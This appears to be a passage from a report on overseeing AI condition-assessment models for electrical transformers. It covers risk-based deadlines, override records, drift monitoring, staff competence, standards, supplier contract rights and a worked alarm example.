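The deadline should depend on what waiting costs. For a transformer with a 7.4% chance of failing within a year, each week of waiting costs the invented company about £15,000 in expected losses, so after four weeks the wait has cost more than the inspection. At a 44% chance, each week costs about £110,000. CIGRE's *Risk and asset health based decision making in existing substations* recommends expressing the consequences of failure in money so that companies can compare different types of equipment. This would also let them set deadlines for transformers and breakers on the same basis.

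Meeting deadlines uses up outages, and staff under pressure may close a case just to be on time. The system should therefore require a test result, a completed repair or an approved override before a case can be closed. Fewer false alarms would also help. Rolles and colleagues describe research that aims to reduce nuisance alarms by setting a separate alarm level for each transformer based on its own gas history.

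### Written reasons for overrides

An engineer can override a model by dismissing its alarm or by treating a transformer as more dangerous than its score indicates. Both need a written reason. One engineer should be able to order an inspection, because an unnecessary one wastes £50,000, but a second engineer should have to agree before an alarm is dismissed, because dismissing a real one can cost £10 million.

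A useful override record includes the engineer's assessment before seeing the model's diagnosis, the evidence the model lacked, and the date the override expires. Suppose an engineer overrides the diagnosis because they attribute the acetylene in the oil to a repair. The override could last until the next oil sample, 30 days later. If the acetylene has risen again by then, the repair no longer explains it and the utility reopens the case.

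Engineers need to give a written reason when they agree with the model as well as when they disagree, or they will learn that agreeing is less work. Writing reasons for 54 alarms a year, at 20 minutes each, would take about 18 hours. Spending ten minutes on each of the 946 transformers without an alarm would take about 158 hours, which would be better spent examining some of them more closely.

### Watching for model drift

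Ofgem lists changes in how sensors sample a signal and in how much staff trust the software among the causes of model drift. Banovic points out that most transformer models assume stable conditions, while load and weather change constantly. The models' results may be roughly right but numerically wrong, and users may not notice.

A utility can detect drift sooner by counting alarms than by counting failures, which are too rare. The invented company expects 4 or 5 alarms a month. It should see 10 or more in less than 2% of months, and none in about 1%. A month without alarms is a reason to check whether the sensors are working, even though it may look like good news. Even if nothing had changed, nearly one year in five would include a month with at least 10 alarms by chance.

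Someone at the utility also needs the authority to stop using the model. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, advises organisations to decide in advance who can switch off a system that isn't working as intended.

NIST is also planning a version for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives examples of the AI systems it might cover, including plant monitoring that detects when conditions have moved outside the range for which the model was verified, and diagnostic assistants whose reasons an auditor can trace. The note contains no guidance yet. The final version may not have "AI" in its title, because NIST is replacing the term with "super intelligence" in its communications after an executive order in September 2026.

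### Keeping people who can challenge the model

If software handles all the routine cases, new engineers get little practice in reading gas histories, and eventually nobody may be able to recognise a wrong diagnosis. A CIGRE working group on grid operation warned in 2024 that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of what AI does to the network, and the same could happen with condition assessment.

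ISO 55001 now requires companies to check periodically that staff are still competent and to keep necessary knowledge up to date. The standards committee's summary doesn't explain how to test whether someone can challenge a model. One way is to have each specialist assess 20 files a year without seeing the model's output. At an hour a file, five specialists would spend 100 hours a year on this, and the company could also regularly compare their assessments with the model's.

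Small companies may have to share specialists or hire them from outside. They should arrange this in advance, because an adviser who has never seen the company's records will be slow to help with an urgent alarm.

### Management standards and internal audit

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for AI, roughly as ISO 55001 is for asset management. It requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself. Its list of controls includes event logs, monitoring and the division of responsibilities with suppliers. Outside bodies can certify that a company complies, but the certificate applies to the management system and doesn't show that the company's models are accurate.

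Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board or audit committee, not to the managers they check. Their professional body in the UK and Ireland, the Chartered IIA, wrote *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input* in response to an Ofgem consultation that closed in August 2026. It recommends that companies keep track of where they use AI, including AI inside suppliers' products. At the institute's roundtable, some energy companies said they were still trying to find this out, while others already kept AI registers. The institute also wants clear accountability, traceable outputs, procedures for escalating problems, continued monitoring after installation and regular reports to the board, with the most scrutiny for the riskiest uses.

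The institute wants internal auditors to check that the controls around a model work, rather than repeat the model's technical tests. The institute has an interest in recommending more internal audit, but auditors are well suited to this task because it requires persistence more than knowledge of neural networks.

Auditors should choose their sample from laboratory results and model alarms, then follow each one to see what happened. An auditor who picked 20 work orders at random could never have found the wet bushing at North Hyde if nobody had raised a work order for it.

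### What to require from a supplier

A utility that buys a model depends on the supplier for much of this information. Ofgem thinks users should be able to find out where a product uses AI, how it can fail and how to recognise misleading results. For a condition model, the contract should include at least these rights:

| Right | What the utility should get | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The number of real failures, the source of the labels, and results for each design and type of fault | Buying a model that nobody has tested on similar transformers |
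| Notice of changes | A month's warning, and results from the old and new versions on the same records | An update that moves a suspect transformer down the ranking unnoticed |
| Logs after a failure | Every score, with its input data and the model version | An investigation that can't explain a healthy rating |
| Known faults | Prompt warning of errors that other customers find | Repeating another utility's mistake |

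If a supplier refuses to share test data because they belong to other utilities, an independent tester could run the model on records that neither the supplier nor the utility has seen. Hourly scores for 1,000 transformers take up only about 9 gigabytes a year at one kilobyte each, so lack of storage is a weak reason to delete logs. The utility should keep its own copy of them in case the supplier goes out of business.

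### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose the invented company has all these controls, and its model raises an alarm on transformer 417:

| When | What happens | Who decides | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The model diagnoses arcing; the chance of failure is 7.4% | Software opens a case and orders an oil sample | Score, input data and model version |
| By Monday, 13:00 | The duty engineer accepts the case and finds no recent repair that could explain the gas | Duty engineer | Name, time and the engineer's own view of the gas history |
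| By Wednesday, 17:00 | The laboratory confirms the gas, and the engineer hears an unusual noise from the tank; the chance is now 44% | Duty engineer orders an inspection within ten days and asks the control room to reduce the load | Both findings, and which of them the model already had |
| Thursday | The first free outage is five weeks away, so the planner escalates the case | Head of operations postpones another job | The two risks, and a new deadline for the other job |
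| The next Wednesday | Inspectors find burnt paper near a winding; the chance is now about 99% | Asset manager keeps the transformer off | Photographs, and the opinion of a specialist who has not seen the model's diagnosis |
| Within five working days | The asset manager asks for a replacement | Investment committee | Evidence, cost and alternatives |
| After removal | Engineers dismantle the transformer | Asset manager closes the case | What they found, for the next test of the model |

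Thursday's decision is the most important. Waiting five weeks would have cost about £540,000 in expected losses. If the transformer in the postponed job has a 3% chance of failing in a year, delaying that job by five weeks costs about £29,000. The new deadline for that job matters because National Grid first postponed SGT3's maintenance in favour of work it considered riskier.

These figures spread the risk evenly over the year, which may be too optimistic for a transformer that is arcing. If the acetylene were rising daily, the duty engineer should switch the transformer off on Wednesday and explain afterwards.

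### When the signature becomes a formality

One objection to requiring a signature on every output is that the signer will soon stop reading them. Almost all the outputs will be unremarkable, and experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect careful attention to the thousandth one. The signature may then do harm by making the company believe that someone has checked the output.

The best response is to review by risk. Engineers examine alarms, unfamiliar designs and cases near a threshold for action, and nobody signs the rest individually. The head of asset management signs the rule that transformers without alarms stay on the normal inspection timetable, and is accountable for it. This is more honest than collecting 946 individual signatures, and it fits the consequence levels that Idaho National Laboratory uses to sort AI applications.

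The company can also review a random sample of the transformers without alarms, mainly to find bad data. If 5% of the files contain an outdated or missing test, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one such file. The same sample has only about a 5% chance of including the one transformer that is going to fail, so it is a poor way to find missed failures. At an hour each, the 50 reviews take less time than five minutes on each of the 946 files.

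Planted test cases show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A utility could take the old file of a transformer that failed, attach a healthy score and see whether the reviewer objects. If the utility planted 12 such cases a year, a reviewer who can spot 90% of them would almost always catch at least 9, so a result of 5 or 6 would mean the review isn't working. Reviewers should know that test cases exist, and the software must stop a planted case from sending a crew to a real substation.

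### Controls with evidence behind them

No utility appears to have published a measurement of how any of these controls affected its equipment failures. The evidence is indirect, and for some controls there is none:

| Control | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|
| Testing on equipment the model has not seen | Good evidence that it exposes weak models, mostly from other machines |
| Making people responsible for accuracy | Flight-simulator experiments found less automation bias |
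| Recording an opinion before seeing the model's | Experiments found more independence, but not necessarily more accuracy |
| Planted test cases | Airports use them; untested on asset engineers |
| Named decision-makers and deadlines | North Hyde shows what can happen without them; nobody has measured the benefit |
| Override reasons, drift checks, skills, supplier rights and internal audit | Professional judgement |
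| Certification to ISO 55001 or ISO/IEC 42001 | Professional judgement |

When the evidence for a control is weak, a utility has more reason to hesitate if the control would take a lot of effort. Adding a deadline to an existing database takes little work, while a full safety case could take specialists months.

A large utility could measure the effect of deadlines fairly easily by introducing them in half of its regions, chosen at random, and counting how many serious warnings were still open after 30 days in each half. Late responses are far more common than failures, so the utility might have an answer within a year.
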